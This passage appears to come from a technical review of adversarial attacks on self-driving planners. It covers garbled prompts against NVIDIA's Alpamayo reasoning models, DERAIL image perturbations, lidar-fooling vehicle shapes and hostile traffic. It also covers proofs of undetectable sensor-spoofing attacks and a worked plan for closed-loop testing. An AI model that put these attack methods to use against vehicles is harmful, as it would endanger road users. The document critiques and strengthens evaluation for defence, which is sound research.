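The open-loop and closed-loop tests of Alpamayo 1 differed in many ways besides replanning, so the differences between their results don't measure the effect of replanning. The increase from 34 to 72 would suggest that feedback made the model much easier to attack, but the success rate for its reasoning fell from 77–89% in open loop to 48–62% in closed loop, which would suggest the opposite.

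| | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled prompts | Up to 100 for each moment | One at each step |
| Measurement | Average error of a planned path | Error in the car's actual position |
| Extra error required | 1 m | 0.5 m |
| Opportunity to succeed | One moment | Any few consecutive steps in a drive |
| Test material | 195 moments | 50 clips |

The search makes success more likely in open loop, while the lower threshold and the longer drive make it more likely in closed loop. Using the 1 m threshold in closed loop too reduces the rates there to 58% and 34%, but the two tests still differ in the search and the length of the drive.

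### How the closed-loop test counts a success

A car can stray from the recorded drive even with a clean prompt, so Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtracted the error of a clean run:

excess(t) = D′(t) − D₀(t)

D′(t) is the distance at step t between the car with garbled prompts and the position of the recorded car at the same time. D₀(t) is the same distance for the car with a clean prompt. The attack succeeds if there is a window W, at least w steps long, in which the average excess is above the threshold:

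(1/|W|) × Σ excess(t) > 0.5 m, summed over the steps in W

The default window is four steps. The following invented example shows how the rule works, with distances in metres.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled prompt, D′ | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Clean prompt, D₀ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Excess | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

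The average excess over steps 2 to 5 is 0.575 m, so the attack counts as a success. However, the paper's appendix states a stricter rule that requires the excess to be above 0.5 m at each of the four steps. The example would fail that rule because only steps 3 and 4 are above 0.5 m. The appendix gives exactly 72% and 48% for the stricter rule, so the main results probably use that rule.

Both versions exclude drives that would have gone badly anyway. If the clean run strays 2 m and the garbled one 2.3 m, the excess is only 0.3 m. They also exclude brief spikes, though this makes little difference because a car's position can't jump. Requiring one step above the threshold gives success rates of 76% and 50%, and requiring eleven gives 68% and 40%.

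The subtraction can also miss real changes. If the clean car is 0.6 m to the left of the recorded path and the garbled one is 0.6 m to the right, the cars are 1.2 m apart but the excess is zero.

On the other hand, the rule counts some changes that hardly matter. It compares positions at the same moment, so a car that follows the right path slightly late still has an error. At 10 m/s, a delay of a twentieth of a second produces an error of half a metre. A car that drives 0.1 m/s slower than the recorded one reaches the same error in five seconds.

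### Changed reasoning, changed path

A language model measured changes in reasoning by comparing each explanation with one from a clean prompt. It scored changes in the object that mattered, the object's relation to the car, the risk and the planned action. In closed loop, the attack changed these parts in 48 to 62% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 40 to 44% for Alpamayo 1.5. The appendix gives much higher figures for the default window, 78 to 90% for Alpamayo 1 and 76 to 82% for Alpamayo 1.5, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

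In the open-loop search, garbled prompts at least doubled the length of the explanation in 25% of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 10% for Alpamayo 1.5. Longer explanations slow replanning. In NVIDIA's own timing, writing 40 tokens (words or parts of words) took 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed for a plan. An explanation twice as long would raise the total to about 169 milliseconds, reducing the replanning rate from ten plans a second to six. The search also found prompts that left the explanation empty, in 5% of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 9% for Alpamayo 1.5, but this never happened in closed loop.

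In the open-loop test, changes in reasoning were only weakly correlated with changes in the path. The reasoning could change a great deal while the path stayed almost the same, and the reverse also happened. The collision rate of Alpamayo 1's planned paths fell by 0.9 percentage points when the search changed the model's reasoning, but rose by 5.8 points to 15.6% when the search changed the path.

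There are good reasons for this weak link between the explanation and the path. A new explanation may not require a new path, since a car slows down for a pedestrian much as it does for a red light. The action expert can also rely on the images. Garbled text may affect the path without changing the explanation, because the first part of the prompt comes before the car's past motion in the input and can alter how the network processes that motion.

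Even without an attack, the planned path did not always match the explanation. In a small version of the model described in *Alpamayo-R1*, the two matched in 62% of cases before reinforcement learning. Training that rewarded only explanation quality lowered this to 53%, while training that also rewarded agreement between the explanation and the path raised it to 85%. A monitor that checked only the explanations could therefore miss some dangerous paths.

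### Why the random errors did not cancel

The spelling mistakes were independent from step to step, but their effects on the path may not have been. If almost any garbled prompt makes the model drive a little more slowly, the path errors are in the same direction and add up instead of cancelling.

Random errors also do not fully cancel over a short time. Suppose the toy car receives a false reading of 1 m to a random side in every cycle. If it starts in the middle of the lane, seven errors in a row on the same side keep it more than half a metre off centre for four cycles. A series of 200 coin tosses contains seven or more identical results in a row about 80% of the time, so a 20-second drive at ten cycles a second is quite likely to meet the study's criterion at some point, although the errors average out to zero over the whole drive.

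Errors along the road may not fade. A car can use lane markings to see that it is too far to the left, but it has no way to tell that it is half a metre behind the recorded car, and no reason to catch up. In the toy model, this is like setting k to zero. If each step randomly puts the car 5 cm further ahead or behind, the typical error after 100 steps is 5 × √100 = 50 cm, which is the threshold. Teymoorianfard and colleagues did not separate errors along the road from sideways errors, so we can't tell how many of their successes came from errors along the road.

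A useful comparison would keep one garbled prompt for a whole drive. If that did far more damage than changing the prompt at every step, some of the random errors must have been cancelling each other out. A fixed error would also be closer to a real mistake in transcribing a spoken command.

### Could the window rule raise the success rate?

An attack counts as successful if the excess is large enough in any window, so the test in effect picks the worst few steps of each drive. This could raise the measured success rate considerably, because clean runs also differ from one another. The action expert starts from random values, and *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) notes that Alpamayo 1.5 provides no score for choosing the best of several paths. The clean run that Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtracted is therefore just one of many the model could have produced.

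If two clean runs had a 5% chance of differing enough in any two-second stretch to count as a successful attack, then over ten independent stretches about 40% of drives (1 − 0.95¹⁰) would count as successful attacks without any attack. These numbers are invented. The researchers could easily have measured the real rate by treating a second clean run as if it were an attack, but they report no such test.

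Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the whole success rate. In the open-loop test on Alpamayo 1, the success rate for the path rose from 15% with a 12-token prompt to 34% with 29 tokens and 53% with 51 tokens. It also rose with the amount of garbling. Differences between clean runs should not depend on prompt length or garbling, so they probably account for less than half of the 34%.

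The closed-loop evidence is less clear. With a threshold of 3 m, the attack still succeeded in 32% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 20% for Alpamayo 1.5. Small random differences alone would rarely put two cars 3 m apart, but they could if one car entered a junction just before a gap in traffic closed and the other had to wait.

### Few of the deviations led to collisions

The attack changed Alpamayo 1's path in 36 of the 50 clips but added only three or four collisions, which is weak evidence of danger. If collisions were equally likely to appear and disappear between two runs, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight. For Alpamayo 1.5, the analysis of what preceded each incident includes no collisions. That model often left the road even without the attack, and the attack sometimes reduced how often this happened.

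Some of the collisions may be artifacts of the simulation. In the tests NVIDIA reported in *Alpamayo-R1*, the other vehicles in AlpaSim repeated their recorded movements. If they did so here too, a vehicle that would have braked on a real road could rear-end a car that fell behind schedule.

Deviation was also an unreliable warning. Just before Alpamayo 1's four collisions, the average excess deviation was 0.67 m, but before its six departures from the road it was only 3 cm. Before two incidents in which Alpamayo 1.5 drove in the wrong lane, the car with garbled prompts was on average 2.1 m closer to the recorded position than the clean one. The path criterion would count neither of these last two differences as a success, although both preceded serious errors.

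### A rule-based text filter

Teymoorianfard and colleagues also tested a filter that repairs the text before the model receives it. The filter changes everything to lower case, removes symbols and extra spaces, replaces each misspelled word with the closest match in a short list, and then restores basic formatting. The researchers chose fixed rules because a language model would take too long to correct the text while the car was moving.

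In the open-loop test on Alpamayo 1, the filter cut the overall success rate of attacks on the model's reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%. The researchers also report large reductions for attacks on the path. The remaining 42.8% is surprisingly high for a prompt whose correct wording is known. Some words may have been too badly scrambled to repair, but some of the successes may reflect only the model's random variation over up to 100 attempts. Running the search with an ungarbled prompt would show how many successes random variation could explain.

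The fixed prompt doesn't need a filter, because the car's software can store the correct wording and prevent anything else from changing it. Navigation commands are harder to protect. A filter with a short word list can correct a misspelled "left", but if an error turns 200 m into 300 m, both are valid distances and the filter can't determine which one the passenger meant.

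## The same planners tested with and without replanning

ReasonBreak's open-loop and closed-loop tests differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of replanning. Other attacks, such as DERAIL, have been tested only in open loop. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) used DERAIL to make planners choose new paths, and up to 51% of those paths ended in a collision. A real car would have driven only the first fraction of a second of each path before replanning.

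### How a small margin lets a perturbation switch the path

DERAIL works on planners that choose from a fixed list of candidate paths. A network scores each candidate from the camera images and outputs the highest-scoring one. DiffusionDrive has 20 candidates, which it refines in two steps before choosing. Three versions of another planner, GTRS, have 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 candidates. None of the four then does a geometric check of whether the chosen path hits another vehicle or leaves the road.

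Suppose a safe path scores 5.0 and a path into the car ahead scores 4.8, a margin of 0.2. If a perturbation lowers the first score by 0.11 and raises the second by 0.11, the dangerous path scores higher, 4.91 to 4.89. A change of only about 2% in each score has switched the plan from the safe path to the dangerous one.

Bouzidi and colleagues express this as a condition. Let Δ be the amount by which the perturbation changes the network's internal map of the scene, and L the most that any score can change per unit of Δ. The dangerous path can win only if:

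2 × L × Δ > margin

The factor of 2 appears because one score can fall while the other rises. The proof shows only that a perturbation of this size is necessary to switch the path, although the paper calls it sufficient. Above this size, an attack's success still depends on whether some change to the image moves both scores in the right directions.

The results give little support to the researchers' other argument, that a longer list of candidate paths is easier to attack because it contains more dangerous paths with scores close to the best. GTRS-Dense has the longest list and resisted the attack best. GTRS-Aug combines the same kinds of score but has half as many candidates, and it did much worse.

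The attack is white-box. In the main test, the researchers changed each colour value in the front camera's image by at most 8 of 255 levels and computed a new perturbation for every frame. They optimised the perturbations to produce plans that went farther forward or to the side, or braked more abruptly. In another test, they digitally placed an adversarial patch on a vehicle 5 to 10 m away and kept the same pattern for a whole recorded drive.

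The planning score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, progress and comfort. A plan that causes a collision or leaves the road scores zero. The table shows how much each attack lowered this score, and the share of plans that ended in a collision without and with the attack. The collision rates without an attack differ because the patch test used only scenes with a suitable vehicle nearby.

| Planner | Score drop, new perturbation for each frame | Collisions | Score drop, fixed patch | Collisions |
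|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 60.0% | 1.0% → 38.4% | 13.4% | 1.3% → 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 80.1% | 11.3% → 50.7% | 2.9% | 9.3% → 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 72.9% | 9.5% → 45.0% | 7.4% | 2.6% → 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 39.8% | 7.9% → 25.8% | 3.3% | 0.7% → 2.9% |

The paper's conclusion gives a maximum collision rate of 60.4%, but in the results this is the share of GTRS-DP's plans that left the road. The reported 100% attack success rate is not very informative, because an attack counted as successful if it lowered a drive's score at all. By that definition, a patch of random noise succeeded in 42 to 55% of drives but hardly changed the average score.

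DP-Attacker, an older attack with the same pixel limit, maximised the planner's training error instead of the danger of its plans. It lowered the scores by 16 to 45%. Compared with this, aiming at dangerous paths made a large difference.

Bouzidi and colleagues think the fixed patch did less damage because one pattern had to work in many different scenes. That can't be the whole explanation, because in their smaller test a single fixed perturbation covering the front camera's whole image still lowered scores by 28 to 76%, compared with 47 to 74% for perturbations made for each frame. The patch's small area probably mattered too. Even the patch's modest effect may be overstated, because the researchers optimised and tested each patch on the same drive.

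### What a single four-second plan leaves out

All these figures come from NAVSIM, which simulates a car following a single plan for four seconds while the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements. The planner cannot revise the plan during that time, as Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues point out in *Comfortably Stuck* (2026). An appendix to *Off the Rails* calls this closed-loop evaluation. A simulated controller does keep the car on the planned path, but the planner receives no new images.

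A car that replans ten times a second drives only the first 2.5% of each four-second plan. If NAVSIM finds a collision three seconds ahead, the car would compute about 30 more plans before reaching that point. If the attack affected only one frame, most of these collisions would probably not happen, because the car would follow the bad plan for only a tenth of a second.

If the attack continued, the result would depend on whether successive plans erred in the same direction. DERAIL's search rewards sideways movement in either direction, so one plan might veer left and the next right. In the toy model, a car with such errors sways but stays in its lane. The search also rewards plans that go too far forward, and those errors would tend to add up. But another part of the search rewards abrupt braking, which could cancel some of the forward error. Bouzidi and colleagues did not test any of this.

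Computing time would also hinder the attacker. Each perturbation took one to two seconds to compute on the researchers' graphics card, and in that time a planner running at ten plans a second would have used 10 to 20 new images. The attacker can prepare the single fixed perturbation in advance, so it may be the greater threat to a moving car, even though it usually did less damage in NAVSIM.

The collision rate in closed loop could also be higher than in NAVSIM, because compounding errors may make later plans unsafe even if the first four seconds are safe. NAVSIM's figures are good evidence that DERAIL makes planners choose bad paths, but they set neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often an attacked car would crash.

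### Searching for attacks with and without the car's reaction

An attacker can look for the worst case in two ways:

without reaction: maximise harm(a, recorded path)

with reaction: maximise harm(a, path the car drives under a)

Here, *a* is the attack, such as a pattern, a shape or the movement of another vehicle. In the first search, the car's path stays the same whatever the attacker does. In the second, each change to the attack also changes the path, so every trial needs a new simulated drive.

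#### Vehicle shapes that mislead lidar

An early comparison of the two searches used lidar-based driving systems. In *ADV3D*, Sarva, Wang and colleagues (2023) changed the shape of the nearest vehicle ahead in 100 recorded highway scenes. They kept the shapes within the range of real vehicles and tried up to 100 in each scene, looking for errors in detecting vehicles and forecasting their movements, and for uncomfortable plans.

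The researchers ran the search once with the car following its recorded path and once with the car driving itself (closed loop). They then tested both sets of shapes in closed loop. The table gives the results for two systems. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a high value means an abrupt ride.

| System and measure | Original shape | Optimised without reaction | Optimised with reaction |
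|---|---|---|---|
| First, detection precision | 88.2% | 88.3% | 80.1% |
| First, sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 0.194 | 0.207 | 0.265 |
| First, jerk (m/s³) | 0.331 | 0.337 | 0.401 |
| Second, precision in locating occupied space | 83.1% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Second, sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 0.263 | 0.279 | 0.308 |
| Second, jerk (m/s³) | 0.315 | 0.424 | 0.431 |

The shapes optimised without reaction had almost no effect on the first system's detection and slightly improved the second system's, while those optimised with reaction worsened detection in both. However, both sets of shapes raised the second system's jerk by about the same amount.

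Sarva and colleagues concluded that attacks found in open loop do not transfer well to a car that reacts. A likely reason is that reacting slightly changes the distances and angles from which the car sees the vehicle ahead, so a shape chosen to mislead the detector may no longer do so.

The harm was small, since even the largest sideways acceleration in the table is gentle, and the study did not report collisions. In one scene, the researchers also let the surrounding traffic react. Shapes optimised without allowing for the car's reaction cut detection precision there from 98.7% to 59.3%, and shapes optimised with it cut precision to 52.1%, so most of the drop did not depend on allowing for that reaction.

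#### Hostile traffic

*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured crashes more directly. Its attack controls up to three other vehicles and doesn't tamper with the sensors. One vehicle tries to hit the car being tested, while the others limit that car's room to escape without touching it. The tests used nine-second scenes based on Waymo's recordings of real traffic. The attack software used the first second of each scene to plan the attack for the remaining eight.

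The attack succeeded in 92.6% of scenes when the car repeated its recorded path, but in only 39.0% against a learned driving policy. All seven older methods in the comparison also succeeded less often against the learned policy. For example, CAT fell from 91.4% to 30.3%, and a simple rule-based attack fell from 100% to 65.6%. The results for the older methods come from other papers, so small differences between methods mean little, but the drop is large in nearly every case.

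Wang and colleagues then tested three controllers that could respond during the drive. After a failed attempt, their software used the car's actual path as the new target and adjusted the attack based on how the car had escaped. If the car had braked early, for example, the next attempt delayed the threat to leave less room for braking. The software could retry up to five times in each of 500 scenes.

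| Controller | Success at first attempt | Success with up to five retries | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, a car-following rule | 47.4% | 55.4% | 8.0 ± 2.5 points |
| Cruise | 44.6% | 51.8% | 7.2 ± 2.3 points |
| Expert | 39.0% | 53.0% | 14.0 ± 3.2 points |

Wang and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly with the 92.6%. The recorded car could do nothing to avoid a crash, and it followed exactly the path the attack was designed for. Each controller would have driven a slightly different path even in ordinary traffic, so some attacks may have missed because the car was a few metres away, not because it braked or swerved. A useful control would make the car repeat the path that the controller had driven without an attack, and aim the attack at that path. Any remaining drop in success would then come from the car's reaction.

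The gain from retries also needs a control, because five more attempts give an attacker five more chances to succeed even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. Comparing these retries with five random changes to the attack would show how much of the gain came from feedback.

#### Why the results are compatible

The KG-ASG results show that reacting protects a car from many attacks designed for a fixed path. ADV3D shows that an attacker can find stronger attacks by including the car's reaction in the search. In a closed-loop test, a perfect search that includes the reaction can never do worse than one that ignores it, because every attack available to the second is also available to the first. A real search may do worse, because simulating every trial takes a lot of computation and the attacker can run fewer trials.

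We cannot infer from this reasoning how the best attack on a reacting car compares with the best attack on a car that cannot react. In the KG-ASG tests, the reacting car remained much safer even after the retries. In contrast, the road patch used against OpenPilot was designed around the car's predicted steering, and OpenPilot helped the attacker by reacting to the false lane and following it. A controller that brakes for a hostile vehicle is responding to a real hazard.

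### What each test platform lets the car do

Part of the disagreement between studies comes from the platforms, which differ in how far they let a planner act on its own decisions. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues compare several of them. NAVSIMv2 adds starting positions away from the recorded path to test recovery, but still calls the planner only once for each plan. HUGSIM reconstructs recorded scenes so that the car can leave its original path and still receive realistic images, but its score rates the planned path instead of the one the car drives.

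NeuroNCAP also reconstructs recorded scenes, and it puts another vehicle on a collision course with the car to test whether the planner avoids a crash. Bench2Drive uses CARLA's computer-generated scenes, and AlpaSim, the simulator in the ReasonBreak tests, uses recorded drives.

| Platform | New images after the car moves? | Main limit for testing attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | No | One plan, simulated for four seconds |
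| NAVSIMv2 | No, but some plans start from displaced positions | The planner never revises a plan |
| HUGSIM | Yes | The score rates planned paths |
| NeuroNCAP | Yes | Only stationary, oncoming and side threats |
| AlpaSim | Yes | Traffic repeated its recorded movements in NVIDIA's tests |
| Bench2Drive | Yes | Images are computer-generated |

Realistic images rendered from a reconstructed scene are most reliable near the original camera positions. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) found missing areas and misshapen vehicles when they moved the car or other vehicles to positions that the recording covered poorly. An attack that pushes a car far off its path would take it to such positions, and a later failure might then come from bad images instead of the attack. CARLA can draw the scene correctly from anywhere, but its images look less like those from a real camera.

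### Open-loop scores that did not predict safety

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) tested the same planners on an open-loop platform, Challenger, and a closed-loop one, NeuroNCAP. Challenger adds video of a vehicle that passes close to the car without hitting it. The researchers gave DiffusionDrive extra training on four kinds of scene and compared its collision rates in the two tests.

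| Extra training for DiffusionDrive | Collisions in open loop | Collisions in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67% | 37.5% |
| Returning to the path | 0.86% | 34.7% |
| Scripted threats | 0.78% | 34.3% |
| Scenes made with Challenger's method | 0.63% | 38.8% |
| Attacks designed against DiffusionDrive | 1.02% | 19.2% |

Training on Challenger-style scenes gave the best open-loop results but no improvement in closed loop. The option that did best in closed loop came last of the four in open loop. Seyam and colleagues concluded that open-loop Challenger scores do not track closed-loop safety on these planners.

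The open-loop test's design explains much of this. Challenger uses the recorded drive as the correct answer, and in that drive the car does not react because the other vehicle passes safely. A planner that has learned to continue without reacting can therefore do well in this test. In NeuroNCAP, the other vehicle is on a collision course, so continuing without reacting causes a crash.

The conclusion is less clear for SparseDrive, the other planner in the study. Its rankings in the two tests match, except that scripted threats and Challenger-style scenes swap places. However, the differences in its open-loop collision rates are small compared with the variation between training runs, so the agreement may be partly luck. Open-loop tests can sometimes give the right ranking, but a researcher cannot tell when they do without also running a closed-loop test.

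Theocharous and colleagues found a similar difference between planners. Extra training on dangerous scenes greatly improved UniAD's open-loop results but only modestly improved its closed-loop results. SparseDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7% to 28.2%.

Before any extra training, SparseDrive had a collision rate of 52.7% in this study and 28.0% in Seyam's, though both papers name the same benchmark. Different ways of averaging the results can cause such differences. For DiffusionDrive, weighting the three types of threat equally gives Seyam's figure of 37.5%, while weighting every run equally gives 29.0%. Comparisons within a study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies, even when the benchmark has the same name.

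These planners often crash even when nobody tampers with their cameras. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of its collisions. A test of DERAIL on DiffusionDrive in NeuroNCAP would have to separate the collisions caused by the attack from those that would have happened without it.

### Planners that get stuck and controllers that take over

Closed-loop tests can also be misleading. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran eight planners on all 220 Bench2Drive routes and found that the comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still (correlation 0.97).

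Bench2Drive divides each drive into one-second segments and measures the share that are comfortable. A stationary car always passes. Errors in the calculation also made ordinary driving almost always fail. For example, the software compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, so the rates appeared about 57 times too large. VAD and UniAD, which stood still almost half the time, had the best comfort scores and the lowest driving scores.

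The researchers corrected the errors and divided each route by distance instead of time, so standing still no longer adds to the comfort score. The score's correlation with standing still fell to 0.06. This matters for attack tests because stopping a car is often the easiest attack, and under the original measure, a patch that held a car in place for a minute could have made the drive appear more comfortable. Collision counts have a similar weakness, since a car that gets stuck early has fewer chances to hit anything.

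Bench2Drive's default controller has a rule, much like NEAT's GPS rule, that can replace the planner's steering with the direction of the next route point. In some scenarios, the rule did this in more than half of all frames.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this rule off for UniAD and VAD on a standard set of ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed, at 52.4 and 52.5. They also tested a car that ignored its cameras, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered only toward the route points. It scored 48.6, close to both planners' scores under the default rules. Ten routes are a small sample, but UniAD clearly depended heavily on the controller.

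An attack test with this controller could therefore make a vulnerable planner appear robust. It could also make a robust planner appear vulnerable, if the controller cancels a swerve that would have avoided an obstacle. If the car will use the same controller, these results are accurate for the whole system, but not for the planner alone.

Only two of the eight planners, UniAD and VAD, pass their waypoints to this controller. The rule therefore did not affect SimLingo, which JackZebra led to false destinations on Bench2Drive routes. TCP was not among the eight, so this study does not show whether a similar rule was active when JackZebra hijacked that planner.

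The route points a planner receives in a test can be farther away than those in its training data. The next point was usually about 5 m ahead in UniAD's and VAD's training data, but during the test it was typically 65 m ahead for UniAD and 17 m for VAD. With the steering rule off, moving the points closer raised UniAD's score from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3. A planner given unfamiliar route data may respond differently to an attack, so a tester should correct the distances before testing attacks.

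### A worked test plan

Suppose a team wants to know how well replanning protects a planner against a perturbation of its front camera. It chooses 200 scenes in a closed-loop simulator and runs the planner through each one under five conditions.

| Condition | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| Clean images | How often the planner fails by itself |
| Random perturbation of equal size | The effect of any disturbance |
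| Fixed attack, optimised on recorded drives | The effect of an adversarial pattern |
| Attack optimised while the car reacts | What the attacker gains by allowing for replanning |
| The same attack, removed after 0.5 or 2 seconds | Recovery with accurate images |

The random perturbation should change the same pixels by the same amount as the attack. The two searches for an attack should have the same number of trials, since the second could otherwise do better only because it had more of them. The team should also test both attacks from starting positions and in traffic that it did not use in the searches.

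Before the first run, the team decides what counts as a failure. It records collisions, lane departures, long stops and completed routes separately, because an attack that stops the car may lower the number of collisions. It also drives every scene a second time with clean images and scores that drive as if it were an attack. The ReasonBreak tests did not include this check.

#### How many scenes are enough

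The following results are invented. In one run of each scene, the car crashes in 4 scenes with clean images, 6 with the random perturbation, 18 with the fixed attack and 44 with the attack optimised while the car reacts. Both attacks cause a crash in 10 scenes, only the fixed attack does in 8, and only the attack optimised while the car reacts does in 34.

The difference between the two attacks is (34 − 8)/200, or 13 percentage points. Because both attacks used the same scenes, an approximate 95% interval is:

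13 ± 100 × 1.96 × √(34 + 8 − (34 − 8)²/200) / 200 = 13 ± 6 points

The true difference is likely to be between about 7 and 19 points, so allowing for the car's reaction clearly made the attack stronger. With only 20 scenes and the same proportions, the interval would be 13 ± 19 points, and the team could not tell whether the search had helped. Even if no car crashed in 200 scenes, the true crash rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

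A single run of each scene is not enough when traffic or the planner behaves randomly. The team could run every condition five times and average the results for each scene. To estimate the uncertainty, it would then draw 200 scenes at random from its list, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference. It would do this 10,000 times and take the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Wang and colleagues used this method, called bootstrapping, for their 500 scenes. The team should draw whole scenes rather than individual runs, because runs of the same scene are not independent.

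#### Removing the attack

For the last condition, the team saves the full state of the simulation and the planner when it removes the attack. It then measures how long the car takes to return to its normal path and whether it crashes on the way. The team should remove the random perturbation at the same moments, for the reasons shown in the robot-arm study. A crash after removal counts as a failure even if the car was already steering back.

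#### Changing only the replanning

These five conditions measure how a replanning car copes with the attacks. To isolate the effect of replanning, the team repeats the drives with the same planner, attack and controller, but has the planner make a new plan every 0.1, 0.5 or 4 seconds, depending on the run. The four-second setting resembles NAVSIM, except that the drive continues after the first plan.

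If the fixed attack causes fewer crashes as replanning becomes more frequent, new images are helping the car. If the attack optimised while the car reacts causes more crashes, replanning is repeating or enlarging the error. The team should search for a new attack at each replanning rate, because an attack designed for a car that replans ten times a second may not suit a car that replans twice a second. It should also test with clean images at every rate, since holding a plan for four seconds would cause some crashes without any attack.

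#### Cost

The searches would take most of the computing time. In one ADV3D scene, a search with 100 trials took about 20 hours on a graphics card, or 0.2 hours per trial. At that rate, searching for attacks in all 200 scenes while the car reacts would take about 4,000 hours. Five runs of each scene under the five conditions would take another 1,000 hours, or 1,200 if both removal times are tested.

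Seyam and colleagues found a faster way to search for dangerous scenes involving hostile traffic. They copied the last part of the planner and gave it vehicle positions directly, so the search did not require images. Finding 50 dangerous scenes took about 30 hours, compared with an estimated 4,300 if they had rendered every attempt. This shortcut does not work for camera perturbations, because those attacks alter the images that it skips.

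A team with less computing time could search on fewer scenes and then test the resulting patterns on the rest. If the patterns failed there, the planner might be robust, or the search might have been too short. Doubling the number of search trials would help distinguish the two. If the crash rate kept rising, the first result would have overstated the planner's robustness.

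## Defences built around the whole loop

Detectors such as AD² check whether images are consistent with other cameras and with earlier frames. An attacker who controls all the relevant data can remove any inconsistency. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) derives conditions under which such an attacker can force a vehicle into danger while even the best possible detector does little better than guessing.

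### Attacks that no detector can find

A detector's false-alarm rate is how often it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong, and its detection rate is how often it raises one during an attack. A useless detector that sounds an alarm at random 5% of the time has a rate of 5% for both. Khazraei and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can have a detection rate above its false-alarm rate. A weaker version allows a small difference ε:

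detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ ε, for every detector and at every moment

With ε = 0.02, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would catch the attack at most 7% of the time. The attack is also effective if it moves the vehicle at least a chosen distance α from where it should be at some point.

To achieve both, the attacker makes the sensors report a car in a slightly different place. The camera shows the view from the false position, and the other sensors agree with it. The planner then steers the reported car, but the real car receives the same commands. For a vehicle with linear dynamics, the argument takes three lines:

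real car: x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

reported car: e(t+1) = A e(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

hidden gap, x − e: s(t+1) = A s(t)

Here x and e are the car's real and reported position and heading, u is the steering, and w is random disturbances such as gusts. A describes how the car moves without steering, and B describes the effect of steering. The steering and disturbances are the same in the first two lines, so they cancel in the third. The planner therefore cannot affect the gap between x and e, however often it replans.

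The attack works only if the vehicle is unstable without control, so that a tiny gap grows by itself. An upright pendulum, for example, falls over unless it is balanced. With a hanging pendulum, the gap would shrink and the attack would fade.

The attack requires the controlled vehicle to be stable. The reported motion follows the same equation as an undisturbed car's, so the only unusual thing in the data is the small jump at the start. A good controller soon removes the effect of that jump from the reported position. Khazraei and colleagues point out that better control therefore makes the attack harder to detect.

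The attacker has to know how the vehicle moves and be able to replace its camera images, for example by changing the camera's firmware or intercepting its connection. A printed patch would not be enough. The attacker may also have to falsify other sensors, but doesn't need access to the neural network that interprets the images. If the vehicle's dynamics are strongly nonlinear, the attacker also needs a good running estimate of its true state. Without one, a larger deviation is easier to detect.

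#### A slow drift out of the lane

A car with a slightly wrong heading keeps moving sideways until steering corrects it, because no physical force holds it in its lane. Khazraei and colleagues simulated a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h), starting with a hidden gap of 1 mm in position and 0.057 degrees in heading. The heading gap moves the car 2.5 cm sideways every second, so after 34 seconds it would have used up the 0.85 m of spare room that the toy car had on each side.

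The controller in the simulation acted 100 times a second, so it would issue about 3,400 steering commands in that time without correcting the drift. In the toy model, which has no heading, a hidden gap would stay the same size.

The heading sensor's ordinary errors were typically ten times as large as the false heading. Over 1,000 runs, neither of two standard detectors, each set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, raised more alarms after the attack began than before.

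The simulation supports the argument, but the theorem may not quite cover this car. One of its conditions compares the unevenness of the controller's response with how quickly the controller brings the car back. The paper reports a value of 0.0106 for the car, well below the limit of 0.032, but multiplying its own figures gives about 0.032. The conditions are sufficient for the attack to work but not necessary, so a vehicle that fails them may still be vulnerable.

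The result also does not rule out detection by a sensor that the attacker cannot reach. If satellite positioning had shown the simulated car's true position, it would soon have revealed the drift.

### How many sensors must be correct

An extra sensor can reveal a conflict without showing which sensor is wrong. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved how many sensors a system needs to recover its true state when an attacker has corrupted up to q of them and can make them report anything:

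for any two different states, the number of sensors that can tell them apart > 2q

Suppose a car measures its position in the lane with a camera, a lidar matched to a map, and satellite positioning. The camera places the car 1 m left of centre, while the other two place it in the middle. If the attacker can corrupt only one sensor, the camera must be wrong. This inference works because all three sensors would give different readings at the two positions, and three is more than twice the number of sensors the attacker can corrupt.

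Without satellite positioning, the camera and lidar readings would still conflict, but either sensor could be the corrupted one. More generally, if only 2q sensors can tell two positions apart, the attacker can make q of them report the wrong position while the other q report the right one. The data then fit both positions equally well.

A third sensor helps only if it measures the quantity being checked. A compass shows the same heading wherever the car is in its lane, so in a car with a camera, a lidar and a compass, only two sensors measure lateral position. Several cameras may also provide less redundancy than they seem to, because one patch on the road can cause errors in all of them. The GPS rules in TCP and NEAT avoid the problem by relying on the GPS route being correct.

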